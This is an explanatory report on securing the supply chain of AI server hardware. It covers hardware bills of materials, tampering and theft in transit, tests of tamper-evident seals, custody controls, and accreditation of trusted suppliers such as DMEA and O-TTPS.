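A counterfeiter can buy a broken network card, remove its working secure element and solder it to a fake card. The element will sign a customer's nonce correctly, and its certificate will lead back to the real maker, but this only proves that the element is genuine, not the card. A fake card could also pass the test by forwarding the nonce to a genuine card elsewhere.

How much a successful check proves depends on how hard it is to separate the secret from the thing it is supposed to identify.

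| Where the secret is | What a successful check identifies | What might still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Secure element on a board | The element | Every other part of the board |
| Dielet in a chip's packaging | The dielet | The silicon beside it, if someone has repackaged the chip |
| SRAM PUF | The piece of silicon that contains the memory | Other silicon in the package, and the board |
| PUF cells across a chip | The chip, including the blocks with cells | Blocks without cells, and the board |
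| Routes in a package's base | The base and the routes it tests | The inside of each chiplet, and the board |

Makers can strengthen a weak bond between a security chip and the part it identifies. A dielet's tamper sensors are meant to reveal that someone has removed it, and a secure element can hold a key that the card's main chip can't work without. A PUF is bound very strongly to its own silicon, because a thief can't move the fingerprint without moving the silicon, but it does nothing to attach that silicon to a board.

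The platform certificate can supply that link by referring to each chip's own certificate. But if an attacker leaves the listed chips in place and adds a device to the wires between them, every key will still match.

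## What does a hardware bill of materials add?

Most parts on a server's motherboard have no signing key and no recorded fingerprint. A *hardware bill of materials* (HBOM) is a structured list that can still record what those parts are, who made them and where. A platform certificate mostly covers parts that a technician might replace, such as drives and memory modules. An HBOM can also list the individual chips and capacitors on a board and the factories that made them.

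### What the list records

The usual starting point is *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). A task force of companies and government bodies, organized by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote it for voluntary use. It gives suppliers a common set of fields, so a buyer can search lists from several OEMs in the same way.

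| Question | What the supplier enters |
|---|---|
| What is the part? | Description, version, and the part numbers that its supplier and maker use |
| Who made it? | The maker and, for a chip, the factory and the company that assembled and tested it |
| Where? | A place name, coordinates or a country code for each company |
| Who else could supply it? | An alternate manufacturer for the finished product, and each supplier's share of a component |
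| Which batch is it from? | A date code or lot number |

The framework has a field for the lot but none specifically for a serial number, so it is better suited to describing a product model than an individual server.

Many products contain assemblies that the OEM bought from someone else. CISA recommends a separate list for each assembly, linked to the main list by part number. How deep the lists should go depends on their purpose. A US law bans imports made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region, so an importer may have to trace a product's raw materials. A buyer worried about altered firmware may care only about parts that run code.

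An HBOM also stays useful for longer than a supplier's statement that a server contains nothing from a banned company. That statement covers only the companies banned when it was made. When a government bans another company, the buyer can search the HBOM for it.

### Later guidance and the CycloneDX format

Tate, Jones and Dennis observed in *Comparing Bills of Materials* (2024) that lists of software components have developed much faster than lists of hardware components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updates software guidance from 2021. For hardware, the White House budget office's January 2026 memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), still points to the 2023 framework. The memo requires federal agencies to keep a complete hardware inventory but lets them choose whether to use the framework.

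Guidelines from India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In (2025), go further. They call for a complete HBOM with all hardware supplied to government, the public sector and essential services. The required details include serial numbers, firmware versions and known vulnerabilities. The guidelines use the word "must" throughout but are not legally binding, according to *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners.

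CERT-In prefers machine-readable formats such as CycloneDX, which began with software and now also covers hardware. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 of CycloneDX a formal standard. CycloneDX lists each piece of hardware as a component of type "device" with labeled properties. An example from CycloneDX describes an industrial temperature sensor by its function, serial number, lot number, production time and position on the board ("PCB1, slot 5"). The example also links to the designers' and the factory's parts lists.

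Converting a list from CISA's framework to CycloneDX takes some work. In CISA's 2023 comparison, none of the fields for a company's location had a direct CycloneDX equivalent. A supplier could add custom fields, but a buyer's software would have to be set up to recognize each supplier's field names.

### Searching the list for one server board

The server board and companies in the list below are invented. Each extra number marks a deeper level, so part 1.3.1 is inside assembly 1.3.

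| Item | Part | Supplier | Maker and place | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server board SB-200 | Alder | Alder, Mexico | Same board from Birch, Taiwan |
| 1.1 | BMC chip B-26 | Cedar | Foundry Nine, Taiwan | None |
| 1.2 | Flash chip F-512 | Elm (70%) | Foundry Nine, Taiwan | Fir's equivalent chip (30%), also from Foundry Nine |
| 1.3 | Power module P-12 | Hazel | Hazel, Vietnam | None |
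| 1.3.1 | Voltage controller V-8 | Larch | Larch, Malaysia | None |
| 1.3.2 | Capacitor, 10 microfarads | Not named | Not given | Not given |
| 1.4 | Network module N-2 | Maple | Maple, Thailand | None |
| 1.4.1 | Network chip N-40 | Oak | Foundry Seven, South Korea | None |
| 1.4.2 | Flash chip F-16 | Not named | Not given | Not given |

A hardware bill of materials helps a buyer find which machines contain a newly suspect part. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Larch's V-8 voltage controller. The buyer searches for V-8, finds it in the power module and traces the module to the board. Neither part has a substitute, so if all 1,000 servers in the order use this board, all of them are affected.

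Fir's flash chip is harder to trace. Fir supplies 30% of the flash chips the OEM buys overall, which suggests about 300 affected servers, but this order could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of Fir's chips. To find the affected servers, the buyer needs a record for each serial number.

Inconsistent names can also make parts hard to find. CISA points out that "Samsung DDR4 64GB Memory" could mean any of 21 part numbers, and that Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 processor is also called SM8350. Mergers add to the problem because a part from Cerent, which Cisco bought, may appear under either company's number.

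*Which parts have a single source?* The BMC chip, power module, voltage controller, network module and network chip have no substitute. The main flash chip has two suppliers, but both rely on Foundry Nine, so a fire there could stop deliveries from both. The buyer can see this only because the list names the foundry as well as the supplier.

*Which suppliers are unnamed?* The list doesn't name the suppliers of the capacitor or the network module's flash chip. The buyer should ask about the flash chip first, since it probably holds firmware. Leaving out an assembly's parts is more misleading than leaving a supplier's name blank. If Hazel had not listed the parts in its power module, a search for V-8 would have found nothing, and the buyer might have concluded that the servers were safe. Suppliers should therefore mark any assembly whose parts they have not listed.

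A supplier named in a hardware bill of materials may still need further research. A US law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Hytera, a radio maker, or from its subsidiaries and affiliates. CISA notes that the ban therefore covers equipment sold under the PowerTrunk brand, which a search for "Hytera" would miss.

### Design, as-built and reported lists

People use the name "HBOM" for three lists that can look almost identical.

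| List | What it contains | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Design list | The parts that the factory should fit, including approved substitutes | The OEM's engineers, for each model |
| As-built list | The parts that the factory did fit in one server | The factory, for each serial number |
| Reported list | The parts that a running server can detect | Software on the server, at each check |

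The server board table is a design list. CycloneDX's *Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM)* places the format between the engineers' list and the factory's list, but says it can also describe an "as-built" product. cdxgen's *cdx-hbom*, a free tool, produces the third kind by collecting an inventory from a running Linux machine or Mac, though its output is also called an HBOM. CERT-In's guidelines mix the first two, asking for one HBOM per model but including in the minimum contents a serial number, which belongs to a single unit. CERT-In also tells buyers to copy the supplier's list, add details of the equipment they own and update it after each repair. Over time, this can give a buyer something close to an as-built list.

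A parts list can reveal tampering only when it is compared with another list. Suppose the as-built list for one server records Elm's flash chip, but an inventory tool now finds Fir's. The design list allows either chip, so comparing the inventory with the design list would show no mismatch. Comparing it with the as-built list shows that either somebody changed the chip after assembly or the factory recorded the wrong one.

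Comparing the as-built list with the design list can reveal a part that the engineers never approved. This comparison works only if the factory records what its workers fitted. A dishonest factory could copy the design list and call it an as-built list.

Comparing the bill of materials with the reported list has the same weakness as a platform certificate, because a replacement with a copied serial number will match. It also misses most of the board, because software cannot read anything from capacitors and many small chips. For those parts, someone has to inspect the board and check it against the bill of materials. CERT-In recommends audits that look for hidden or undeclared components. These audits are easier when the bill of materials gives each part's position, because the inspector can question anything in a place that should be empty.

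The buyer must also know that nobody has edited the HBOM. The OEM signs a platform certificate, but CISA's framework left how to verify an HBOM's origin and integrity to future work. In the meantime, a buyer can ask the OEM to sign the HBOM as well.

### The dispute over disclosure

Manufacturers' main objection is that an HBOM reveals trade secrets. The best-documented dispute over this concerned a proposal by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep certain Chinese and Russian technology out of vehicles with wireless connections. Under the proposal, carmakers and importers of the connection hardware would submit an HBOM when they declared that their products complied.

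The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, replied that supplier names are proprietary in a highly competitive industry. It suggested that companies certify that they have an HBOM and show BIS the relevant sections of it during an audit or investigation. It also wanted BIS to delete the information afterward.

BIS conceded more than the carmakers had asked for. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), requires companies to investigate their supply chains, certify the result and keep records that BIS can demand to see. Those records may include an HBOM but don't have to. BIS also removed drawings and technical information from its definition of an HBOM, and replaced "comprehensive list" with "formal record" because "comprehensive" was hard to define.

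BIS refused to rely on record-keeping alone. It argued that companies would have little reason to change suppliers in advance, and that recalls rarely reach every vehicle on the road with a banned part. It had also found that public data often doesn't show whether a supplier has ties to China or Russia.

This compromise works for a regulator, which can demand the records and punish a false certificate. A company buying 1,000 servers has those powers only if its contract grants them. CISA's framework left open what rights customers have to an HBOM and which contract clauses they should use. A buyer who can't get the full list could ask for the right to have specific questions answered, such as whether any server contains a V-8 controller. The OEM would keep its suppliers' names private, but the buyer would have to trust the OEM's answer.

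When a chip runs short, a factory may switch to another approved supplier halfway through an order, and an HBOM for the whole model won't show which servers changed. CISA's framework records the parts at the time of sale and suggests a new HBOM when the vendor changes the product's version, but a switch between approved parts may not count as a new version. CERT-In's solution is to generate the lists automatically so that they match what the factory is building. That seems right for chips, since a factory that already records the lot numbers it uses could link them to each server's serial number.

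It makes less sense for resistors and capacitors, which usually have no individual identity. A factory can normally record only which reel or lot they came from. Some companies told BIS that an HBOM should cover only electronic components that execute software. BIS kept a broader definition, but its rule leaves out hardware that does not contribute to a vehicle's communications. The proposal gave brackets, fasteners and passive electronics as examples. For a buyer concerned about firmware, leaving out capacitors saves a lot of work and loses little useful information. However, an inspector looking for an added part needs to know where the capacitors belong, because an attacker could disguise a small chip as one.

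A full list would also help an attacker. Anyone with the server board's HBOM would learn that Larch's factory in Malaysia supplies the voltage controller for every board, and could try to bribe someone there. CERT-In considers HBOMs highly sensitive design information and tells organizations to encrypt them and restrict access. The cdxgen tool hides identifiers in its output by default, so a buyer who wants to compare serial numbers has to turn this off.

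Secrecy protects some fields much more than others. An attacker can buy one server, open it and read many of the part numbers off the chips, but doing so won't reveal the suppliers' shares, the alternate factories or the lots in another customer's order. An OEM therefore has a stronger case for restricting information about suppliers and individual servers than for hiding the basic list of parts.

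### How complete are the lists in practice?

There seems to be little public evidence on how often an HBOM matches the board it describes. CISA's 2023 framework called for proof-of-concept testing and acknowledged that suppliers and buyers could not yet exchange lists reliably.

Many hardware bills of materials would probably have gaps below the first level of suppliers. BIS found that carmakers usually have strong relationships with their direct suppliers but know much less about who supplies those companies. A single vehicle may involve hundreds of suppliers. BIS also allows companies to rely on their suppliers' statements, so a mistake three levels down can reach the final certificate unnoticed.

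Electric utilities may have even less information. In August 2026, Executive Order 14421 gave the US Energy Department power to restrict grid equipment with certain foreign links, including links through its components. In *Executive Order 14421*, a blog post from a company that sells product security services, McConnell (2026) claims that most utilities' records trace equipment only to the vendor named on the purchase order. The department's detailed rules are due around December 24, 2026.

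Better lists cost money, and the US government has become more skeptical of paperwork as a security measure. Vought's memo withdrew earlier software requirements as "unproven and burdensome", though it also criticized them for neglecting insecure hardware. A server buyer can limit the cost by requesting full detail, and as-built records that tie parts to each serial number, only for parts that run or store code. Before paying for these records for the whole order, the buyer could open a few servers and check how well the lists match the boards.

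## What happens to hardware in transit, and what can custody controls prevent?

A parts list describes a server as it left the factory, but someone can still alter the server in transit. The clearest evidence that this has happened to network equipment comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter item, describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to surveillance targets. Staff redirected the shipments to a secret location, carefully opened the packages and installed "beacon implants", which later contacted the NSA's computers, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. The author, a manager in the agency's hacking unit, ranked these operations among the unit's most productive. One beacon made contact after several months and gave the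 agency a way to explore the surrounding network. Journalist Glenn Greenwald published the item in May 2014 from files that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

An insider wrote this account for colleagues, so it is strong evidence that interdiction happens. It doesn't give the number of shipments, how long each one was missing, or whether any carrier or manufacturer knew. It also doesn't say whether a beacon was altered firmware or an added circuit, which matters to a buyer because attestation would probably miss an added circuit. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) reported Greenwald's statement that the agency repackaged devices "with a factory seal". The newsletter item mentions only repackaging, so it does not prove that the NSA could reproduce a manufacturer's seals.

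Other public evidence is less detailed. The German magazine Der Spiegel had already reported, citing NSA documents, that the agency sometimes intercepted packages of electronics and added spyware. The agency would not answer specific questions about its hacking, according to WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. Maass's *Core Secrets* describes further leaked documents, which define supply-chain operations as intercepting a target's equipment to modify it and suggest that undercover agents in the field might do some of this work. All these documents concern the NSA and its partners. Other governments with influence over ports and carriers could presumably do the same, but that is an inference from their capabilities.

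One of the newsletter's photographs shows a box with the logo of Cisco, a US maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama in May 2014 to ask for new standards of conduct for surveillance. In 2015 the company's security chief, John Stewart, said Cisco had begun shipping equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them. This makes a target's package harder to identify by its label, but it doesn't help if the attacker can read the manufacturer's order records.

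### Cargo theft in 2025 and 2026

Theft shows how easily outsiders can reach a shipment. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) reports that losses in the US and Canada rose 60% from 2024, based on data from CargoNet, the company's theft-reporting service. The number of incidents barely changed, at 3,594, but thieves were choosing more valuable loads. This continued in 2026. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that over the first nine months, reported thefts fell 25% from a year earlier while the average value rose 72%. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) puts that average at $448,456.

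These totals include copper, seafood and all other cargo. For AI equipment alone, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $150 million in losses by Overhaul, a company that sells shipment monitoring. Overhaul also reports that AI-related thefts have increased 34% since 2024 and that the value of the stolen goods has more than doubled. Overhaul benefits when shippers worry about theft, but Verisk's data point the same way. *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (Verisk, 2026) lists business computers and network equipment among organized groups' favorite targets, and notes that loads worth several million dollars often travel as ordinary freight.

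Some of the largest thefts happened while the goods were stationary. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that thieves took more than $7 million in NVIDIA chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, within a day of the chips' scheduled delivery to the server maker Super Micro. In July 2025, thieves in Reno, Nevada, drove off at night with a trailer that held about $15 million in semiconductors and Apple products. Security cameras at the warehouse recorded the theft, according to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*, but did not prevent it. Police found the trailer two weeks later, empty and about 280 miles away.

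Other thieves trick the shipper into handing over the goods. The FBI's public warning *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes criminals who break into a trucking company's accounts and accept real shipments in its name. They hire a driver who may know little about the scheme, change the destination on the paperwork, and transfer the load to an accomplice. The trucking company may not find out until someone calls about a missing load it never agreed to carry.

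A few groups use force. In August 2026, TechSpot reported staged car crashes against trucks carrying technology under escort. Three people in cargo security suspected that the truck drivers had taken part, though the cases were unresolved.

Someone who steals servers by changing a delivery address could instead alter them and forward them to the buyer, though none of these thefts is evidence of covert alteration. Stolen equipment can also be recovered, as in June 2026, when sheriff's investigators near Chicago found about $1 million in data center equipment that had disappeared in Florida. Buyers should not install recovered servers as new, since unknown people had them after the theft.

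### Controls on the way to the data center

A chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and in what condition they handed it over. Shippers combine it with physical and electronic controls that each cover a different kind of interference.

| Control | What it can detect or prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | A trailer or crate that somebody opened without restoring the seal | A practiced attacker who restores or copies the seal |
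| Tamper-evident packaging | Torn film, cut tape or a replaced box | An attacker with matching materials |
| Location sensor | A detour, an unplanned stop or a theft | Tampering at a planned stop |
| Shock sensor | A hard drop or collision | Careful handling |
| Two-person handover | A mistake or a single dishonest worker | Two workers who cooperate |
| Vetted carrier | A company with a bad record or no real business | A criminal using a good carrier's account, or a corrupt employee |
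| Secured storage | Outsiders who try to reach waiting goods | Anyone with permission to enter |
| Photographs and weights | A missing crate, a substitute or damaged packaging | A change too small to see or weigh |
| Chassis-intrusion switch | Someone lifting the server's cover | A change that doesn't require lifting the cover |
| Locked firmware settings | Changes through the server's ordinary menus | Direct access to the flash chip |

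A numbered seal works only if the sender sends the recipient its number separately from the shipment. If the number appears only on the driver's paperwork, a dishonest driver can fit a new seal and print a new page to match. Customs officers may also lawfully open a crate and fit their own seal, so the buyer should confirm any such inspection with customs or the customs broker.

Location sensors are good at finding stolen goods. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that a hidden GPS tracker led investigators to one of the trailers near Chicago. But a sensor reports only its own position, so a thief who finds it can leave it behind or put it in another truck. A sensor inside each crate is harder to separate from the server than one on the trailer. Some sensors also detect light, which can show that somebody opened the crate even if it never left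 its route.

In a two-person handover, the person releasing the goods and the person receiving them both check the seals and sign. Each has a reason to record any damage, to avoid being blamed for it later. The protection is stronger if they work for different companies. David Warrick, an Overhaul executive, told Rogelberg that theft rings have recruited drivers and warehouse operators, so a second signature from the same depot may add little protection.

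Vetting a carrier does not prove that the driver at the loading dock works for it. The FBI recommends confirming every pickup by a second method and photographing the driver, the driver's license, the vehicle and its plate. For an AI server order, the sender could call the carrier on the number in the contract, not the one in the latest email. Checks need to continue after the truck leaves because, as Verisk (2026) warns, a criminal can bypass controls that cover only the choice of carrier by changing the delivery address during the trip. The sender and the buyer could agree that any change of address requires a call to a named person at each company.

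Weighing a crate can reveal that someone has removed a server or replaced it with junk, but it is much less useful for finding an implant. A server with eight GPUs can weigh more than 100 kilograms, and a scale that reads to the nearest 100 grams will not register an added chip that weighs two or three grams. Photographs of the packaging, or of the server's interior if the integrator takes them, won't show a small component under a heat sink either.

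The last two controls are in the server itself. A chassis-intrusion switch trips when someone lifts the cover, and a small battery can preserve the record until the server has power again. Some machines also lock themselves, as the HP Inc. laptop did in NIST's laboratory. The integrator should clear the record after its last work on the server and note the time, or the buyer will not know whether an attacker or an ordinary cable change tripped the switch. The buyer also relies on the firmware that reports the switch, which someone with administrative access may be able to reset.

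The integrator locks the firmware settings with a password, which it sends to the buyer separately from the server. A warehouse worker then can't use the firmware menus to change the boot order or turn off secure boot. Someone with the time and equipment to rewrite the flash chip directly can bypass the password, though the altered firmware might still fail attestation.

### How well do seals work?

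The best public tests of seals come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could get past it without leaving traces that its normal inspection would find, so cutting it off did not count.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, tested 94 seal designs, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and three electronic seals. They defeated all 94, using tools and supplies that anyone could buy. Their 132 successful attacks took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, and averaged 4.3 minutes.

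A decade later, the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these results for the fastest attack on each seal:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one practiced person | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
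| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Spending more on seals hardly increased the time needed to attack them. The most expensive seal cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar per seal added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack. The correlation between price and attack time was weak, at 0.10. High-tech electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones.

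These times may make attacks look easier than they would be in practice. They apply to someone who has already rehearsed, and Johnston acknowledged that becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. The team also ran rigorous blind tests with real inspectors or users for only 7% of the attacks, or about 28. For another 34%, it had no user or application to test against and relied on its own judgment. In most of the remaining cases, users agreed, after a demonstration or briefing, that the attack would work. An alert inspector might therefore have caught some of the attacks the team counted as successful. The tests are also at least 20 years old, though a buyer would need independent results to know whether a newer seal is better.

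Training might help more than a new product. According to Johnston, 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, more often a change in how people install and inspect the seal than a change to the seal itself. He recommended showing inspectors samples of attacked seals so they know what to look for. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that users and makers almost never adopted the simple changes that would help.

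Johnston also argued that ordinary seals have a basic design flaw, because they must preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects them, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh copy. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of an "anti-evidence" seal. When staff close a crate, this seal stores information showing that nobody has opened it, and opening the crate instantly erases that information. If the information were a secret code known only to the sender and the buyer, an attacker could break the seal but would not know which code to put back.

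A weak seal can still be worth using because it exposes careless thieves and shows which crates people have opened for ordinary reasons. Los Alamos cautioned that defeating a seal does not mean defeating the whole security program, since an attacker may also have to get past guards, cameras and a second person at the handover.

### TAPA and C-TPAT

Buyers can ask a carrier to meet a published security standard. The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group that grew out of technology companies' concern about theft, publishes separate requirements for warehouses and trucks. The requirements have graded levels and cover areas such as alarms, cameras, locks, access lists and driver training. Independent auditors certify the higher levels, but companies can certify themselves at the lowest. A buyer should therefore ask which level a carrier has and whether the certificate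 covers the depots on the shipment's route.

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) is a voluntary program that the US customs service began in 2001. Members agree to meet minimum security criteria, customs officers visit to check that they do, and the members' cargo then faces fewer border inspections. The program's original purpose was to stop people from hiding weapons in shipments. It can make containers harder to open unnoticed, but it does not check whether anyone has changed the servers inside.

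C-TPAT requires members to put high-security seals on loaded containers bound for the United States. The international standard for these seals, ISO 17712, grades them mainly by how much force they withstand. Strength helps keep a container locked, but the Los Alamos team defeated seals without leaving them visibly broken. A server buyer can therefore infer little from a "high-security" label about whether the seal would reveal a skilled attack.

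### A custody log with a 14-hour gap

Suppose one truck carries 24 of the order's 1,000 servers, each in its own sealed crate. Every ten minutes, a tracker reports the trailer's position and whether its door is open. The integrator has sent the seal numbers and crate weights directly to the buyer.

| Time | Event | Who recorded it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | Staff load 24 crates and seal the trailer | Two integrator employees and the first driver | Seal numbers, weights and photographs recorded |
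| Monday 18:30 | Truck leaves | Gate guard | Trailer seal matches |
| Tuesday 07:10 | Truck reaches the carrier's depot, a planned stop | First driver and depot clerk | Trailer seal matches |
| Tuesday 19:40 | Tracker sends its last report from the depot | Tracker | Door closed |
| Wednesday 09:40 | Tracker resumes as the second driver collects the trailer | Tracker and second driver | Trailer seal matches |
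| Wednesday 17:15 | Truck reaches the data center | Second driver and two receiving employees | All 25 seals and 24 weights match |

Nobody recorded where the trailer was, or who was near it, between 19:40 on Tuesday and 09:40 on Wednesday. The seals matched and 24 crates of the right weight arrived, which makes ordinary theft unlikely but is much weaker evidence against alteration. At the Los Alamos median of 43 seconds per seal, a practiced person could get past all 25 seals in about 18 minutes. If altering and repacking a server took 45 minutes, one team could finish 18 servers in 14 hours, or fewer if it had to move the trailer first. An attacker might need to alter only one server to get access to the buyer's network.

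The gap does not show that anyone opened the trailer, however. The tracker's battery may have run down, or the depot's steel roof may have blocked its signal. To see how much a gap should worry the buyer, suppose that someone alters one shipment in 10,000, that every altered shipment has a gap, and that 5% of honest shipments have one too. The chance that a shipment with a gap has been altered is then

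0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. The gap makes tampering about 20 times more likely than before, but an innocent explanation is still far more probable. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A buyer whom a foreign intelligence service wants to spy on should start from a much higher figure than 1 in 10,000.

The buyer can look for evidence covering the gap from someone who did not have the trailer. Some trackers store readings while they have no signal, so the missing door reports may still be on the device. Camera footage from a neighboring business would also help. The depot's own footage and entry records are worth requesting, but they are controlled by the same people the buyer needs to rule out as suspects.

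If no other evidence accounts for the 14-hour gap, the buyer can't tell from the custody record whether anyone tampered with the 24 servers during that time. The buyer should keep them off the network and inspect them more thoroughly than the rest of the order, including opening the cases. A good contract would also let the buyer refuse a shipment with a long unexplained gap without having to prove tampering.

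## What does accrediting a trusted supplier establish?

A custody log is only as reliable as the companies that keep it. Accreditation checks those companies, and the ones that design and make the parts, before they handle an order. An auditor examines a company's staff, premises and procedures and decides whether it meets a published standard. In attestation, a verifier tests one device and learns nothing about its makers' working practices.

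Accreditation can address dangers that attestation misses. A factory may have rules that stop any employee from changing a circuit alone, and measuring firmware would not show whether such rules exist. But the certificate applies equally to everything the factory ships. If a thief swaps a network card at a depot, the certificate remains valid, and the buyer has to check the server to find the swap.

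### From one foundry to a list of suppliers

The main US program began with military chips. In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure the chips in weapons and intelligence systems, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* explains that guidance from January 2004 limited the most critical systems to trusted foundries for their custom chips. That year the Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program, which later signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

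IBM left the business in 2014, paying GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its semiconductor operations. That figure comes from *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), a review that Congress ordered from the Air Force's chief scientist. GlobalFoundries' trusted foundry team now has its third consecutive ten-year contract, according to Defense and Munitions' *US government awards Global Foundries new 3 billion dollar 10 year contract*. The Pentagon needs such contracts because governments account for only about 2% of world demand for semiconductors, which gives it little influence as a customer.

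A trusted foundry protects only part of a chip's production. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Pentagon agency that runs the program, therefore also accredits companies that design chips, make the masks used to print circuits, package finished chips or test them. Its list includes aggregators, which combine several customers' designs on one wafer, and brokers, which arrange the work for a customer.

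*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023), a set of slides from DMEA's outreach contractor, reports 83 accredited suppliers with 193 accredited services as of September 6, 2023. An earlier archived page of the Trusted Foundry Program listed 49 suppliers. The total of 83 is approximate, because the groups on the same slide add up to only 74. It also counts government supplier codes rather than companies, and a large company may have several codes.

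A buyer who consults DMEA's current list should check for the right site and activity as well as the company's name. For example, Defense and Munitions reports that the chip maker SkyWater's Minnesota plant earned accreditation in 2010 and again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded, and that its packaging operation in Florida needed a separate accreditation.

### What DMEA looks for

A supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff. Ownership matters because the US government will not clear a foreign-controlled company until it accepts measures that limit the foreign owner's influence. Chesebrough (2024), in a later edition of *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, also lists quality management, process controls, internal and external audits, and a system for tracking approved changes to a product.

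The supplier must also have a chain-of-custody plan for the chips. Staff log who handles the material and keep it in sight, so that an auditor can trace a batch through the plant. These controls resemble the two-person handovers and sealed crates used in shipping, but they start while the chip is still a design file.

In March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer manufacturing process. The number is a rough label for a process's generation, and smaller means newer. As of Coleman's review that August, DMEA had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Current AI GPUs use processes several generations newer, mostly at TSMC in Taiwan, so even a buyer with the Pentagon's influence could not have obtained these chips from an accredited foundry. DMEA has also accredited IBM to provide security services at an unnamed US maker of advanced chips, which suggests that a cleared team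 might one day work inside a commercial plant.

This gap affected a military GPS receiver program that needed a custom chip no accredited foundry could make. The Pentagon refused to waive the rule, so the program's engineers proposed other safeguards and left the secret military features out of the design, to be added after manufacture. The Pentagon eventually approved the plan as a pilot, but getting access to the technology took more than two years.

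### ISO/IEC 20243 and its two routes

Commercial companies more often use the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS). The Open Group, an industry consortium, wrote it, and international standards bodies adopted it as ISO/IEC 20243. It addresses counterfeits and "maliciously tainted" products, meaning genuine ones that somebody has deliberately altered. Its requirements cover the stages from design and sourcing to distribution, repair and disposal, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS)* (2023). IBM's *ISO 20243 Certifications* groups them into product development, secure engineering and supply chain security.

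*O-TTPS Overview* (Linford and Szakal, 2022) explains that a company needs evidence both that it has a written process and that staff follow it. For incoming memory modules, this evidence might be a procedure for spotting counterfeits and a file of completed inspection reports.

A company that assesses itself judges its own evidence and declares that it conforms. If it uses a third party instead, it chooses an assessor recognized by The Open Group and prepares evidence for the assessor to examine. Both routes lead to an entry in the same public register and normally a three-year certificate.

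In mid-2024, The Open Group's *O-TTPS Certification Register* listed 17 third-party certificates, held by 14 companies, and at least 138 self-assessed ones. Many of the self-assessed companies were resellers to the US government. Dell had also self-assessed its computers and infrastructure products, and IBM had self-assessed its hardware. HPE, NVIDIA and Super Micro were not on the register.

A server buyer also needs to read the scope of each certificate. One Foxconn Interconnect Technology certificate covered only a line of sockets for IBM, and one of Seagate's three third-party certificates covered only an online service. The status column is less informative, since another Seagate certificate was still marked "Certified" months after its October 2023 renewal date.

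Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, connects an audit more closely to a product. A licensed laboratory tests a particular version of a product, such as a smart-card chip. At higher levels of assurance, evaluators also visit the chip's development and manufacturing sites to check access controls and the handling of secret data. The site visit supports a finding about one named product, but not about the individual chip a customer receives.

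### What an audit can miss

Auditors read a sample of a company's records. Suppose a plant has 10,000 handover records and an auditor picks 60 at random. If staff left a signature off 10% of them, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one bad record:

1 − 0.90⁶⁰ ≈ 99.8%

If 1% of the records lack the signature, the auditor has about a 45% chance of picking at least one of them. If an insider forged a single record to hide one altered batch, the auditor has a 0.6% chance of picking it, and may not recognize the forgery even then. An audit is therefore good at exposing routine carelessness but will probably miss a single deliberate act, which may be all an attacker needs.

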